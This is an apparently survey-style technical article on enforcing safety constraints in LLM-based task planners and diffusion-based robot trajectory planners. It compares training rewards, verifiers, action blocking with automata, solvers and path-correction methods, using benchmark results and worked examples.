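D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is zero if deleting the constraints doesn't change the probability the model assigns to its plan.

On the travel benchmark TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B met every requirement in 81 of 180 trips (45.0%) with the baseline reward and 101 (56.1%) with the bonus. The benchmark separates users' constraints, such as a budget, from common-sense requirements, which are its closest measure of validity. With the bonus, the share of trips that met all the users' constraints rose from 48.9% to 59.4%, and the share that met all the common-sense requirements also rose, from 74.4% to 81.7%.

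In Blocksworld, the bonus raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.2% on 500 problems, which shows that the model wrote more plans that worked. The result doesn't show that the model became better at obeying added rules, because the "constraints" there are preconditions, such as picking up a block only with an empty hand.

The bonus rewards the model for reacting to a constraint, even if the reaction violates it. A model that booked flights whenever the user asked for none would earn the bonus, and only the reward for a correct plan discourages this, so the size of the bonus matters. Blocksworld accuracy stayed above the baseline for values of α from 0.001 to 0.005 but fell far below it at 0.01. When Qi and colleagues replaced the divergence with a squared difference, the bonus rose sharply after about 120 training steps and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The same model reached 77.2% with a different formula,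 so the low accuracy was due to the objective rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

### A perfect score and a score of 26.5%

GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.5% is hard to reconcile with another result from *SafeGen-LLM*. In a test of how planners cope with large problems, GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, solved all 48 difficult problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers.

The large problems may have had no added constraints, since Fan and colleagues don't mention any in describing this test. Their inclusion of the planner Fast Downward in the comparison also suggests this. According to its *pddl support* page, Fast Downward targets PDDL 2.2 plus action costs. Constraints on a plan's course were only added to PDDL in version 3, so Fast Downward could have handled them only if someone had first rewritten the problems. In *SLoSa*, every problem had a constraint that ruled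 out the usual plan.

The models also answered under different conditions. Xu and colleagues had every model give its plan without writing out intermediate reasoning. Fan and colleagues used the default settings, and GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per problem, which suggests it reasoned at length first. Reasoning can make a difference of this size, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The prompts may also have contributed, since Fan and colleagues told the model to make sure all preconditions held, and Xu and colleagues stated some problems in ordinary language instead of PDDL.

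Other evidence suggests that the 73% rate of precondition violations reflects the test conditions more than a fixed weakness. In the sliding puzzles described earlier, fewer than 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans contained an illegal move. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234 and GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners. The *SLoSa* comparison thus shows that a trained 4-billion-parameter model can beat a far larger one that answers without written reasoning. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 200 prompts with reasoning on would show how much of the gap remains.

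The classical planners failed in a different way on Fan and colleagues' large problems. The paper reports no invalid plans from OPTIC or Fast Downward, but both left many problems unsolved within the limit of 300 seconds. OPTIC solved 22 of 48 problems in Blocksworld and 31 of 48 in Grippers, while Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers. Fast Downward's average times are consistent with nearly all its failures running to the limit. OPTIC's Blocksworld average of 101 seconds is too low for that, so some of its runs probably stopped early for another reason, such as running out of memory.

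### Sending rejected plans back

A verifier can also help after training, as in *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026). A language model first translates the rules into formal logic, and a person checks the translation. The model then writes a plan. If the verifier rejects it, the system reports which step or rule failed and prompts the model for a whole new plan.

In one example, a driver must visit cities C and D before G. The model's first route had five moves and never reached D. After the system pointed out the broken rule, the model returned a route of 11 moves that visited D and then G. On 50 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 solved very few on the first attempt. They solved more with up to 20 attempts, and more still when the system explained the fault instead of only marking the plan invalid.

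Feedback of this kind does little for a model that is far from a working plan. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved 25% of Fan and colleagues' problems with SafePilot and 1% without it. After training, SafePilot raised its score from 95.5% to 97.5%. In *SLoSa*, where Llama-8B had at most three attempts per problem, SafePilot raised its success from 0% to 0.5% before training, from 62% to 68% after copying, and from 74% to 77.5% after reinforcement learning. Training also cut the average number of tokens per problem from 5,186 to 1,783. SafePilot accepts only plans that pass every check, so, like a sound planner, it returns nothing for the problems it fails to solve.

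### Outside the training domains

All these gains come from narrow tests. Fan and colleagues tested their models on small problems, with three to six blocks or two to three cars, from the same four domains as the training problems, though they describe the models as generalising across domains. With 50 problems, a score of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 90%. Xu and colleagues extended *SLoSa* to two household simulators, but trained a separate planner for each.

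Belcamino and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples from ten domains, and it produced valid plans for about 80% of new problems in those domains. In two domains absent from training, it produced no valid plans in 500 attempts, with or without reinforcement learning. The plans mostly respected preconditions but looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The reward of 0.1 for plans that miss the goal can't be the main cause, because the model trained only to copy plans failed in the same way.

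Small changes in wording or layout also matter. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the time stamps and brackets from the training plans, the model's Blocksworld score after three rounds of copying fell from 90% to 4%. Reinforcement learning on the same compact format brought it back to 92%. Fan and colleagues' Qwen3-14B, trained only on PDDL, was less sensitive to a change of format. When they stated the problems in ordinary language, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84%. Its plans became both less valid and less compliant, as precondition violations rose from 4% to 11.5% and safety violations from 0.5% to 4%.

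CARL's improvements carried over only slightly to TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark with real transport timetables. When Qi and colleagues tested the models trained on TravelPlanner on this benchmark, the model trained with the bonus met all the requirements in 1.1% of trips, compared with 0.2% for the baseline.

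## Enforcing constraints while a plan is being written

Training makes a forbidden action less likely, but a trained model can still write one. A program can prevent this by checking each action as the model proposes it and blocking any that would break a rule. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman et al., 2024) tested this approach on household tasks, and *SELP* (Wu, Xiong et al., 2025) tested it on drones and a robot arm. Blocking made plans far more compliant, and it had little effect on whether they reached the goal when the rules were correctly translated into a form the program could check. But it does not prevent dead ends, because a permitted action can still leave the planner with no way to reach the goal.

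### How an automaton blocks an action

Both systems use a language model to translate rules from ordinary language into linear temporal logic. Suppose a drone must visit landmarks A and B, and must not visit A before B. The formula is

F A ∧ F B ∧ (¬A U B),

in which F means "eventually", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and U "until". The last part keeps the drone away from A until it has visited B.

A program then converts the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. The states record the parts of the plan's history that matter to the formula, much like the extra facts that TCORE adds to a planning task. This formula needs four states:

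| Current state | Drone visits A | Drone visits B | Drone goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither visited | Failed | B visited | Neither visited |
| B visited | Finished | B visited | B visited |
| Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A plan satisfies the formula if it reaches "finished", and no sequence of moves leads there from "failed". The program uses this to check the model's choices one at a time. In an example from Wu and colleagues, it works like this:

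1. The model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, with the rest spread over other places.
2. The model picks A, and the program finds that this leads to "failed".
3. Because "finished" is now out of reach, the program sets the probability of A to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.25, so that they add up to one again. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16.
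5. The model picks again, and the program repeats the check until an action passes.

The automata in the actual drone tests were much larger, with 354 states on average.

When Yang and colleagues' system, the Safety Chip, blocks an action, it also gives the model the reason. Without an explanation, the model may propose something similar. In one example, the model proposed walking to the bathroom, but a rule required it to enter the living room first. It then proposed walking to the living room, but another rule required it to enter the bedroom before that. After the second explanation, it wrote a working plan that went through the bedroom, the living room and the bathroom, in that order.

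The Safety Chip also checks the decision to end the plan. Under the rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the robot may open the fridge but cannot end the plan until it has closed the fridge.

### What happened to safety and success

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on solvable simulated household tasks with one to five constraints. One set of tests used only constraints on the order of visiting rooms, while the other included constraints on objects. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, whether or not they obeyed the constraints, and the percentage that violated no constraints.

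| Planner | Rooms: reached goal | Rooms: broke no rule | Objects: reached goal | Objects: broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Blocking | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Blocking, with formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 reached the goal in every run but broke a rule in 44% of them, so those plans were valid but not compliant. Using checked formulas to block steps that broke a rule eliminated the violations and lowered the success rate by only two percentage points.

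Without the expert check, success in the room tests was 22 points lower, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated rules. A wrong formula can block an action that the task requires or allow one that the real rule forbids, which is why both scores fell.

Yang and colleagues also tested Spot, a four-legged robot, on two tasks with up to ten constraints. GPT-4 reached the goal in 98% of runs both with the rules in its prompt and with blocking, but the share of safe runs was 34% with the prompt and 100% with blocking. In both conditions, a separate program supplied the model with the physically possible actions at each step, so the experiment did not test for precondition violations. They assumed that the formulas were correct and that there were no mechanical failures.

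Wu and colleagues put both the goal and the rules into the formula, so their "safety rate" is the share of plans that are solutions. Their completion rate is the share that finish the task, whether or not they follow the rules. For their planner, SELP, they trained a small model, Llama2-7b, on efficient plans and then added blocking.

| Planner | Drone: solutions, % | Drone: completed, % | Drone: planning time, seconds | Arm: solutions, % | Arm: completed, % |
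|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6 | 78.2 | 2.2 | 30.8 | 66.0 |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4 | 91.8 | 28.1 | 73.2 | 86.2 |
| Brute-force search | 84.6 | 84.6 | 140.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| SELP without blocking | 80.8 | 95.4 | 2.9 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| SELP without training | 77.8 | 84.6 | 10.1 | 81.4 | 87.0 |
| SELP | 95.2 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 99.4 |

Adding blocking to the trained model raised the number of solutions and of completed tasks in both settings. More tasks were probably completed because the formula includes the goal, so the program also blocks actions that would make the goal impossible to reach under the rules.

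The two parts of SELP also helped when the model was tested on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. With blocking, a model trained only on the arm tasks solved 86.6% of the drone tasks, while an untrained model solved 77.8%.

Blocking lengthened the average drone flight slightly, from 541.0 to 581.9 time steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the change in the model's probabilities. But the average covers only safe plans, and blocking added safe plans for tasks that the model had previously failed. Those tasks may need longer flights. If the flights for the other tasks stayed the same length, the added flights would have to average about 811 time steps to explain the whole increase, which is long but possible. Blocking does not always make plans slower. For the robot arm, the average time fell slightly, from 816.9 to 805.2.

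### A permitted step into a dead end

A simple example shows how step-by-step blocking can produce plans that obey the constraint but fail to reach the goal. A robot must reach a red ball without unlocking a green door. Route A leads through a one-way gate into a room whose only other exit is the green door. Route B leads through a purple door. The model picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, the robot unlocks the green door in 99% of the model's plans and stays in the room until the plan ends in the other 1%. After B, the robot always obeys the rule and reaches the ball.

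The program lets the robot go through the gate because doing so breaks no rule and the plan can continue without breaking one. It intervenes only when the robot tries to unlock the door, and by then the robot is stuck. The robot still takes route A 90% of the time, and all of those plans now end in the closed room.

The result is very different if the model writes whole plans and a verifier discards those that break the rule. Out of 1,000 plans, 900 take route A, but only 9 of those comply, while all 100 that take route B comply. That leaves 109 plans, of which 9, or about 8%, take route A. If the verifier also discards plans that miss the goal, none of the remaining plans take route A.

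| Method | Plans that take route A, % | Plans that reach the ball, % |
|---|---|---|
| Block forbidden actions one at a time | 90 | 10 |
| Keep only compliant plans | 8 | 92 |
| Keep only solutions | 0 | 100 |

The difference comes from how each method weights an action. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives to action a at some point in the plan, and c(a) the probability that the plan will comply if the model takes a and then continues freely. Keeping only compliant plans gives action a the probability

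p(a) × c(a) / Σ p(b) × c(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available at that point. Blocking replaces c(a) with 1 if any compliant continuation exists and with 0 otherwise. In the example, c is 0.01 for route A and 1 for route B, but blocking gives both a weight of 1. The two methods agree when c is the same for every permitted action.

Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same distortion arises when a program forces a language model's output to follow a grammar, such as that of a programming language. They called sampling with the correct probabilities grammar-aligned decoding. Correcting the distortion only partly solves the problem for planning. Even with the correct probabilities, 8% of the plans in the example take the dead end, because the rule includes nothing about the ball and so allows them.

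Adding "eventually reach the ball" to the formula, as Wu and colleagues would, doesn't help either. The automaton contains no map, so it can't represent that the room has no other exit. Under the formula, the robot could still reach the ball on its next step. An automaton also allows stalling. In the drone example, the drone can fly back and forth between other landmarks forever without the automaton reaching "failed".

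SELP's tests do little to expose this weakness. Every step in the drone tasks sends the drone to a named place, and the published examples have no locked doors or one-way gates, so the formula covers most of what could make a plan fail. It would cover much less in a household where the robot must fetch keys or free its hand.

A program could avoid the dead end by checking, before each action, whether the robot can still reach the goal in the world without breaking a rule. But this check requires solving the rest of the planning task, a problem Bylander proved to be PSPACE-complete in general. Writing whole plans and discarding the bad ones can also take a lot of computation. Getting a solution takes ten plans on average in the example, and would take a thousand if the model chose route B only once in a thousand times.

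### Searching ahead with constraints

Tree search, which tries several continuations before committing to one, is a compromise that takes less computation. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari et al., 2025) combines tree search with constraints that a language model extracts from the user's instructions. In the board game Risk, for example, the model might turn a player's wish to deter an enemy into the constraint "Place 5 troops on Territory A".

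The program then builds a tree of partial plans. At each branch, the language model suggests actions, and the program adds only those that satisfy the current constraint. It scores the results and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. The search runs for only as many rounds as there are constraints.

Alrashedy and colleagues measured how far the program's troop placements in Risk were from those that matched the player's strategy, so lower scores are better. With GPT-4.1, simply asking the model scored 0.60, ordinary tree search scored 0.76, and tree search with the constraints added scored 0.51. The improvement therefore came from the constraints and not from searching alone.

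On 100 examples, applying the constraints during the search gave a score of 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds on average, while filtering the results afterwards gave 0.86 and took 13.6 seconds. Filtering afterwards often failed because an early violation had already spoiled the attempt.

The Risk scores measure how well a plan matches a strategy, not whether the plan works. The share of computer-aided design scripts that ran without errors is a closer test of validity. When constraints guided the search, this share rose from 94.5% to 95.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 89.5% to 92.0% with LLaMA-3, gains of two and five scripts out of 200.

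The method's final check, which runs after the search, can make a plan invalid because it deletes any action that breaks a constraint without repairing the plan. For example, if a robot's plan is to open a drawer and then put a knife in it, deleting the first step would make the second impossible. Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be a partial plan, but they prefer this to presenting a forbidden action as acceptable. They also found that overly strict constraints removed good actions from the search.

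### Leaving the search to a solver

A conventional solver can evaluate the whole plan at once, so it avoids dead ends represented in its model of the task. This removes much of the tension between obeying a rule and reaching the goal, but it takes computing time and requires the task and its rules to be stated correctly.

The brute-force search in Wu and colleagues' tests shows how much computing time enforcing constraints can take. It returned only plans that satisfied the formula, so its solution rate and completion rate were the same. It failed on 15.4% of drone tasks and 26% of arm tasks because it reached the 300-second time limit. SELP needed about six seconds per drone task but is not a complete planner.

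Solvers can be fast enough for narrower problems. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, use one to write training schedules for runners. The language model never writes the schedule. It reads the runner's request and calls functions from a fixed list, such as one that sets the type of run for a given day. The solver then fills in the schedule under five safety rules:

- A week has at most two high-intensity sessions.
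- High-intensity sessions never fall on consecutive days.
- The week's total distance stays below a set limit.
- No single day accounts for more than half of the week's distance.
- High-intensity running makes up at most 10% of the week's distance.

A schedule of only rest days would trivially satisfy all five rules. The solver avoids this by treating the runner's requests as constraints too. But if the language model leaves out a request, the solver can return a safe schedule that is not what the runner asked for.

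Chen and colleagues compared SafeRun with a prompt that listed the rules and with a system in which the model wrote its own planning code. They used 400 request and runner-profile pairs and averaged the results over five models. The last column shows another language model's score, out of 100, for how well the schedule followed the request.

| Method | Returned a schedule, % | Schedule obeyed the safety rules, % | Followed the request |
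|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 79.1 | 69.2 |
| Model writes its own code | 100 | 97.6 | 80.3 |
| SafeRun | 100 | 100 | 81.5 |

Every method, including SafeRun, had a perfect success rate, so that measure does not separate them. The evaluation excluded all requests that conflicted with the safety rules. The request scores are more informative, and enforcing the rules did not generally lower them. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, scoring 79.6 with SafeRun and 81.5 with the prompt alone, but 10.5% of the schedules it produced with the prompt alone were unsafe.

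GPT-5, the strongest model, gained the least. With only a prompt, it already obeyed the rules in 99.8% of schedules, compared with 62% for Qwen3.5. A running schedule is also easy to plan, because its sessions don't have preconditions like a robot's actions do. SafeRun shows that a solver can satisfy rules and requests together, but it doesn't test whether enforcing rules leads to actions that can't be carried out.

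CaStL, the system by Guo and colleagues described earlier, does involve actions with preconditions. GPT-4o translates the goal into PDDL and the rules into a Python program, and a solver finds the plan. One set of tests used a simple house where a robot collects keys and visits rooms, with 11 trials per condition. CaStL solved every problem that had no added rules, only a rule about order, or only a prohibition. It solved eight of 11 when the problem had both kinds of rule.

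Most of the failures that Guo and colleagues describe are translation mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes referred to objects that did not exist, or confused a condition with its opposite. Suppose a robot may enter the backyard only after visiting every other room. If the translation drops a "not", the solver allows the robot into the backyard before it has visited the other rooms and blocks it afterward. The solver would then return a plan that breaks the user's rule, even though it satisfies the mistranslated one.

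Small differences in the prompt had large effects on the translation. When the examples in the prompt came from a blocks domain instead of a kitchen, success on simple kitchen problems with a prohibition fell from 91% to 18%. Splitting the translation into several steps raised success from 27% to 73% in the simple house with both kinds of rule.

Wu and colleagues reduced translation errors by voting. Their system, SELP, rewrites each command in 20 ways, produces ten formulas from each version, groups the formulas that are logically equivalent and uses the largest group. This raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for arm commands. SELP still broke a rule while completing 4.8% of the drone tasks, and the remaining translation errors may explain some of these cases. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions share. The Safety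 Chip's expert check therefore gives stronger protection, but it requires someone who can read the formulas.

Even when the translation is correct, whether the plan works depends on the solver's model of the world. In CaStL's simple blocks domain without added rules, the solver found a correct sequence of actions in all 11 trials, but the motion planner found arm movements to carry it out in only seven.

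### A planner on Mars

Better information about the world can help a planner both meet its constraints and get more done, as it has on NASA's Perseverance rover. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how scheduling software on the rover took control of its activities on 5 October 2023. Until then, staff on Earth had fixed the time of each activity in advance.

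The rover must keep enough charge in its battery and warm its mechanisms to a safe temperature before using them. The heating rule is both a safety constraint and a precondition. Staff on Earth had to guess how long heating and other activities would take, and the generous margins they added often left the rover idle (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The onboard planner measures the actual temperature and charge, and reschedules when an activity ends early or late. Chien's 2026 talk of the same title reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

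By late September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the mission back to the old method, though he gives no count of broken constraints. Staff can also add optional activities that run only if the rover has energy and time to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports an overall gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

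The planner's search is shallow. To save computing time, it places activities one after another and never moves an earlier one within the same round of scheduling. The rover did more with the same safety limits because the planner could replace cautious estimates with measurements.

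## Safety constraints on robot trajectories

The planners described so far choose from a list of actions, which a program can allow or block one at a time. To carry out those actions, a robot needs a trajectory, a path that gives its position at every moment. Each point on the path limits where the next can be, because the robot can only move and turn so fast. If a program moves one point to keep the robot away from an obstacle, the robot may no longer be able to follow the path. Correcting the whole path at once prevents most of these failures. Others come from wrong predictions of how the robot or the people around it will move.

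### How a diffusion planner turns noise into a path

Many recent trajectory planners are diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators. In training, a program takes recorded robot paths and adds random noise to them. If x₀ is a recorded path, the noisy version at noise level t is

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε,

where ε is the noise, αₜ sets how much of the path remains and σₜ sets how much noise there is. The network learns to estimate ε from xₜ. To plan a new path, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, until only a path is left.

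At every step, the network's noise estimate ε̂ also gives a prediction of the finished path, (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ, where xₜ is the noisy path. If αₜ is 0.8, σₜ is 0.6, one coordinate of the noisy path is 1.9, and the network estimates that coordinate's noise at 0.5, then the predicted coordinate is (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 2.

The network learns to produce paths like the recorded ones, so it has no information about obstacles added later. Researchers often impose constraints for these obstacles while the planner is running, so they don't have to retrain the network.

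### Four ways to impose a constraint

The simplest way to enforce safety constraints is filtering, which discards unsafe trajectories after the planner has generated them. This wastes most of the planner's computation when safe trajectories are rare.

Gradient guidance pushes each path away from the obstacles. A function J(τ) adds up how far the points of path τ lie inside forbidden areas, and the program repeatedly takes a small step that reduces it:

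τ ← τ − η∇J(τ).

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance with three such steps per correction and η = 0.05. For a single round obstacle, one correction moves a point by at most 0.15 units, so a point 0.3 units inside the obstacle stays inside. Guidance also changes the robot's positions without checking whether any steering or acceleration would produce them.

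Projection replaces the path with the nearest permitted one. If S is the set of permitted paths, the projection of τ is

P(τ) = argmin ‖z − τ‖² over all z in S,

which means the path z in S with the smallest total squared distance from τ. The result obeys every constraint that defines S, but only those. If S contains every path whose points avoid the obstacles, the nearest one may be impossible to drive. Kim and colleagues' version avoids this by adjusting the robot's controls instead of its positions. At each moment it picks the control u closest to the planned one, subject to the next state f(x, u) being safe, where f describes how the robot moves.

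Barrier functions limit how quickly a point can approach an obstacle. A barrier function gives each point a value b, which is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge. The program requires each new value of b to be at least, say, half the previous one. A point with b = 1 can then move to b = 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, but it can never cross the edge.

### A path around a disc

Correcting a path can make it undrivable. For example, a robot plans to move from (0, 0) to (4, 0) along five waypoints spaced one unit apart, and it can move at most 1.1 units per step. A forbidden disc of radius 0.8 is centred on the middle waypoint, at (2, 0). One correction moves only that waypoint, and another moves all three waypoints between the start and the goal.

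| | Original path | One waypoint moved | Three waypoints moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second waypoint | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.44) |
| Middle waypoint | (2, 0) | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.88) |
| Fourth waypoint | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.44) |
| Longest step (limit 1.1) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| Closest distance to the disc's centre (minimum 0.8) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

After the first correction, every waypoint is clear of the disc, so a program that checks only waypoints would accept the path. But two of the steps are too long for the robot, and the lines between the waypoints cut through the disc. The second correction meets every requirement, so a safe path was available. The first correction missed it because it treated each waypoint separately.

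A stricter speed limit would make the task impossible for any method to complete in four steps. The shortest route around the disc is about 4.32 units long. A robot limited to 1.05 units per step would cover at most 4.2 units in four steps, so it would need a fifth.

### Waypoints stuck at an obstacle's edge

Every point on the disc's edge is equally close to its centre, so correcting the middle waypoint separately could also have moved it to (1.2, 0). That waypoint would then be in front of the disc while the next one stayed at (3, 0), and the 1.8-unit step between them would pass straight through the disc's centre.

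Xiao, Wang and colleagues called this kind of problem a local trap in *SafeDiffuser* (2023), an early method that applies barrier functions while the program removes noise. Two of their three versions try to avoid the trap by enforcing the constraint loosely at first, so that waypoints can still move past an obstacle, and strictly by the end.

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that many methods correct the wrong thing. The constraint applies to the finished path, but these methods force each noisy version to obey it too, which disturbs the process that the network learned. DiRecT corrects the predicted path instead:

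1. It removes some noise in the usual way.
2. It predicts the finished path from what is left.
3. It finds the nearest permitted path to that prediction.
4. It shifts the noisy path by αₜ times the difference between the two.

The third step repeats the projection formula, with an optional objective term for other preferences. The final step returns a permitted path if the solver finds one.

Giaretta and colleagues tested DiRecT in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a corner while avoiding obstacles absent from the training data. In the narrower of two layouts, projecting every noisy version kept the ball safe in 78% of 100 runs, but the average task score was only 0.16. Without added constraints, the score was 1.60 and no run was safe. DiRecT was safe in 94% of runs and scored 1.62. Because DiRecT scored this well under the same constraints, the low score under projection came from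 how projection imposed them.

The size of this effect varies between experiments. In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) trained their own model for the same kind of maze. Projecting every noisy version gave a score of 1.06, but only one of ten runs was safe.

Correcting paths during generation, instead of only at the end, can also help. Amiri and colleagues compared both approaches on eight maps, where teams of 3 to 21 robots had to reach their goals without colliding. With 64 attempts per problem and a medium speed limit, correcting only the finished paths solved 41.9% of problems on average, while DiRecT, which corrects paths during generation, solved 60.1%.

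### Reaching the goal by breaking the rules

Amiri and colleagues' own method, GlobMP, also checks the path between waypoints. It represents the path as a smooth curve made of polynomials, so the robot's squared distance from a disc's centre, minus the disc's squared radius, is also a polynomial in time. The robot stays outside the disc if that polynomial never falls below zero. GlobMP checks this condition over the whole interval, so it would reject the first correction in the disc example.

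In October 2026, the researchers compared GlobMP with ten diffusion planners on a simulated robot arm. The tip of the arm had to reach a line while avoiding six pillars. They then enlarged one pillar from a radius of 3 cm to 8 cm, limited sideways movement and added three small forbidden zones. The narrowest passage was 6.1 cm wide. Of the 96 human demonstrations in the training data, 77 would have violated the constraint on the enlarged pillar, even without counting the other constraints. The table gives results for 100 episodes per method, all with the same trained model.

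| Method | Reached the goal, % | Broke no constraint, % |
|---|---|---|
| No added constraints | 89 | 1 |
| Gradient guidance | 97 | 24 |
| Projection of every noisy version | 79 | 45 |
| SafeDiffuser, original version | 20 | 6 |
| SafeDiffuser, constraint tightened over time | 95 | 2 |
| DiRecT | 97 | 87 |
| GlobMP | 98 | 95 |

With gradient guidance, at least 73 of the 100 episodes must have reached the goal while breaking a constraint. The original SafeDiffuser mostly broke constraints and also failed to reach the goal.

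Giaretta and colleagues tested guidance on an easier version of this task, without the three small zones. Guidance did much better there: it was safe in 88% of episodes and reached the goal in 98%. They also used a different trained model, so the zones may not explain the whole difference.

GlobMP's 95% safety rate is also uncertain because it comes from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a test. Over four seeds and 400 episodes, GlobMP was safe in 86.5% of episodes and reached the goal in 97%. If each seed had 100 episodes, the other three averaged about 84% for safety. DiRecT's 87% comes from a single seed, so there is no clear evidence that GlobMP is safer. GlobMP was also slower, averaging 78 steps in safe episodes compared with 61 for DiRecT. In this test, GlobMP only replaced the projection step inside DiRecT, so it was not a separate planner.

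Both methods were safe far more often than guidance and still reached the goal about as often. Their advantage is much larger than the variation between GlobMP's seeds.

The multi-robot tests give clearer evidence that some failures come from the limits of the planning method. On a map with four areas joined by narrow gaps, GlobMP found collision-free paths for all 20 problems with 12 robots at each of three speed limits, while none of the other methods solved any. On a map with three parallel corridors, however, DiRecT solved at least 90% of problems with nine or more robots at the medium speed limit, while GlobMP solved 60% to 75%.

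Constraints can also help a robot finish its task. Amiri and colleagues used GlobMP to correct the movements of a two-handed humanoid robot in four tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, used camera images to choose constraints, such as areas where a hand had to stay, and GlobMP found a movement close to the original that obeyed them. On every task, the robot succeeded at least as often with the corrections as without them, in 9 or 10 trials per condition. It rarely managed to pull out a tissue without the corrections, but usually did with them. These constraints describe how to do the task well, so they are less likely to interfere with it than a safety rule that blocks the usual route.

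### Safe when planned, unsafe when driven

A robot never follows its planned path exactly. In Amiri and colleagues' maze tests, many paths that were safe as planned led the ball into a forbidden zone. The table gives the percentage of paths that were safe as planned and the percentage that were safe when the ball followed them, with ten runs per method.

| Method | Wide layout, planned | Wide layout, driven | Narrow layout, planned | Narrow layout, driven |
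|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Projection of every noisy version | 100 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| SafeDiffuser, original version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiRecT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rough paths are harder to follow, and guidance produced much rougher paths than DiRecT. But in the wide layout, projected paths were almost as smooth as DiRecT's, measured by acceleration, and 60% of them still became unsafe. Collisions with the maze's walls may have contributed, because these methods explicitly enforced only the new forbidden zones and relied on the trained network to keep corrected paths away from the walls.

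GlobMP left a safety margin around each forbidden zone. The ball strayed more than halfway into that margin but never entered a zone. However, GlobMP produced only one path per layout.

Differences between planned and actual movement also explain most of DiRecT's failures in the robot arm test. Of its 819 planned paths, 815 obeyed all the constraints. In 10 of its 13 unsafe episodes, every plan was safe, but the arm broke a constraint while trying to follow one. Searching for longer would not fix these cases, but a wider margin or a more accurate model of the arm might. However, widening the margin narrows the passages, and too wide a margin leaves no path.

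Another approach is to build the robot's limits into the planner. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu et al., 2025) projects each predicted state onto the set of states the robot can reach from the previous one, during both training and planning.

### A safe move now that leaves none later

A controller that plans repeatedly can also run out of safe moves. Suppose a cart is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second. Each second, it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it travels at the new speed for that second. If the controller plans only one second ahead, it can keep the speed at 3, because the cart will still be 2 metres from the wall. But the cart will then need 2 + 1 = 3 metres to stop, even with full braking, so it will hit the wall. If the controller had started full braking at once, the cart would have stopped after 3 metres, 2 metres short of the wall.

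Control engineers call a controller recursively feasible if having a safe plan now guarantees that it will have one the next time it plans. Without this property, the robot can reach a dead end, as in the room with the one-way gate, except that here the cart's own momentum creates the dead end. The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still. At the next step, the robot can still follow the rest of the old plan and then remain in that state. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves as predicted and no new obstacle appears.

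Safe Model Predictive Diffusion (Safe MPD), a planner by Kim and colleagues, applies this idea to parking. It needs no trained network because it scores random variations of a path directly with a model of the vehicle. At each of 100 denoising steps, it tries 20,000 sets of controls. Before accepting each movement, it simulates a backup plan of braking until the vehicle stops. If the backup would cause a collision, the planner rejects the movement and brakes for the rest of that path. It then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that park well, and runs the same check on the final path.

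Kim and colleagues tested this with 36 obstacles and 100 starting positions per vehicle. Vehicles with a trailer also had to avoid jackknifing, where the trailer folds towards the tractor. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the vehicle parked safely, and the second is the percentage in which it broke a constraint.

| Vehicle | Penalty for unsafe paths | Gradient guidance | Safe MPD |
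|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 / 0 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Tractor and trailer, speed set directly | 64 / 36 | 51 / 43 | 100 / 0 |
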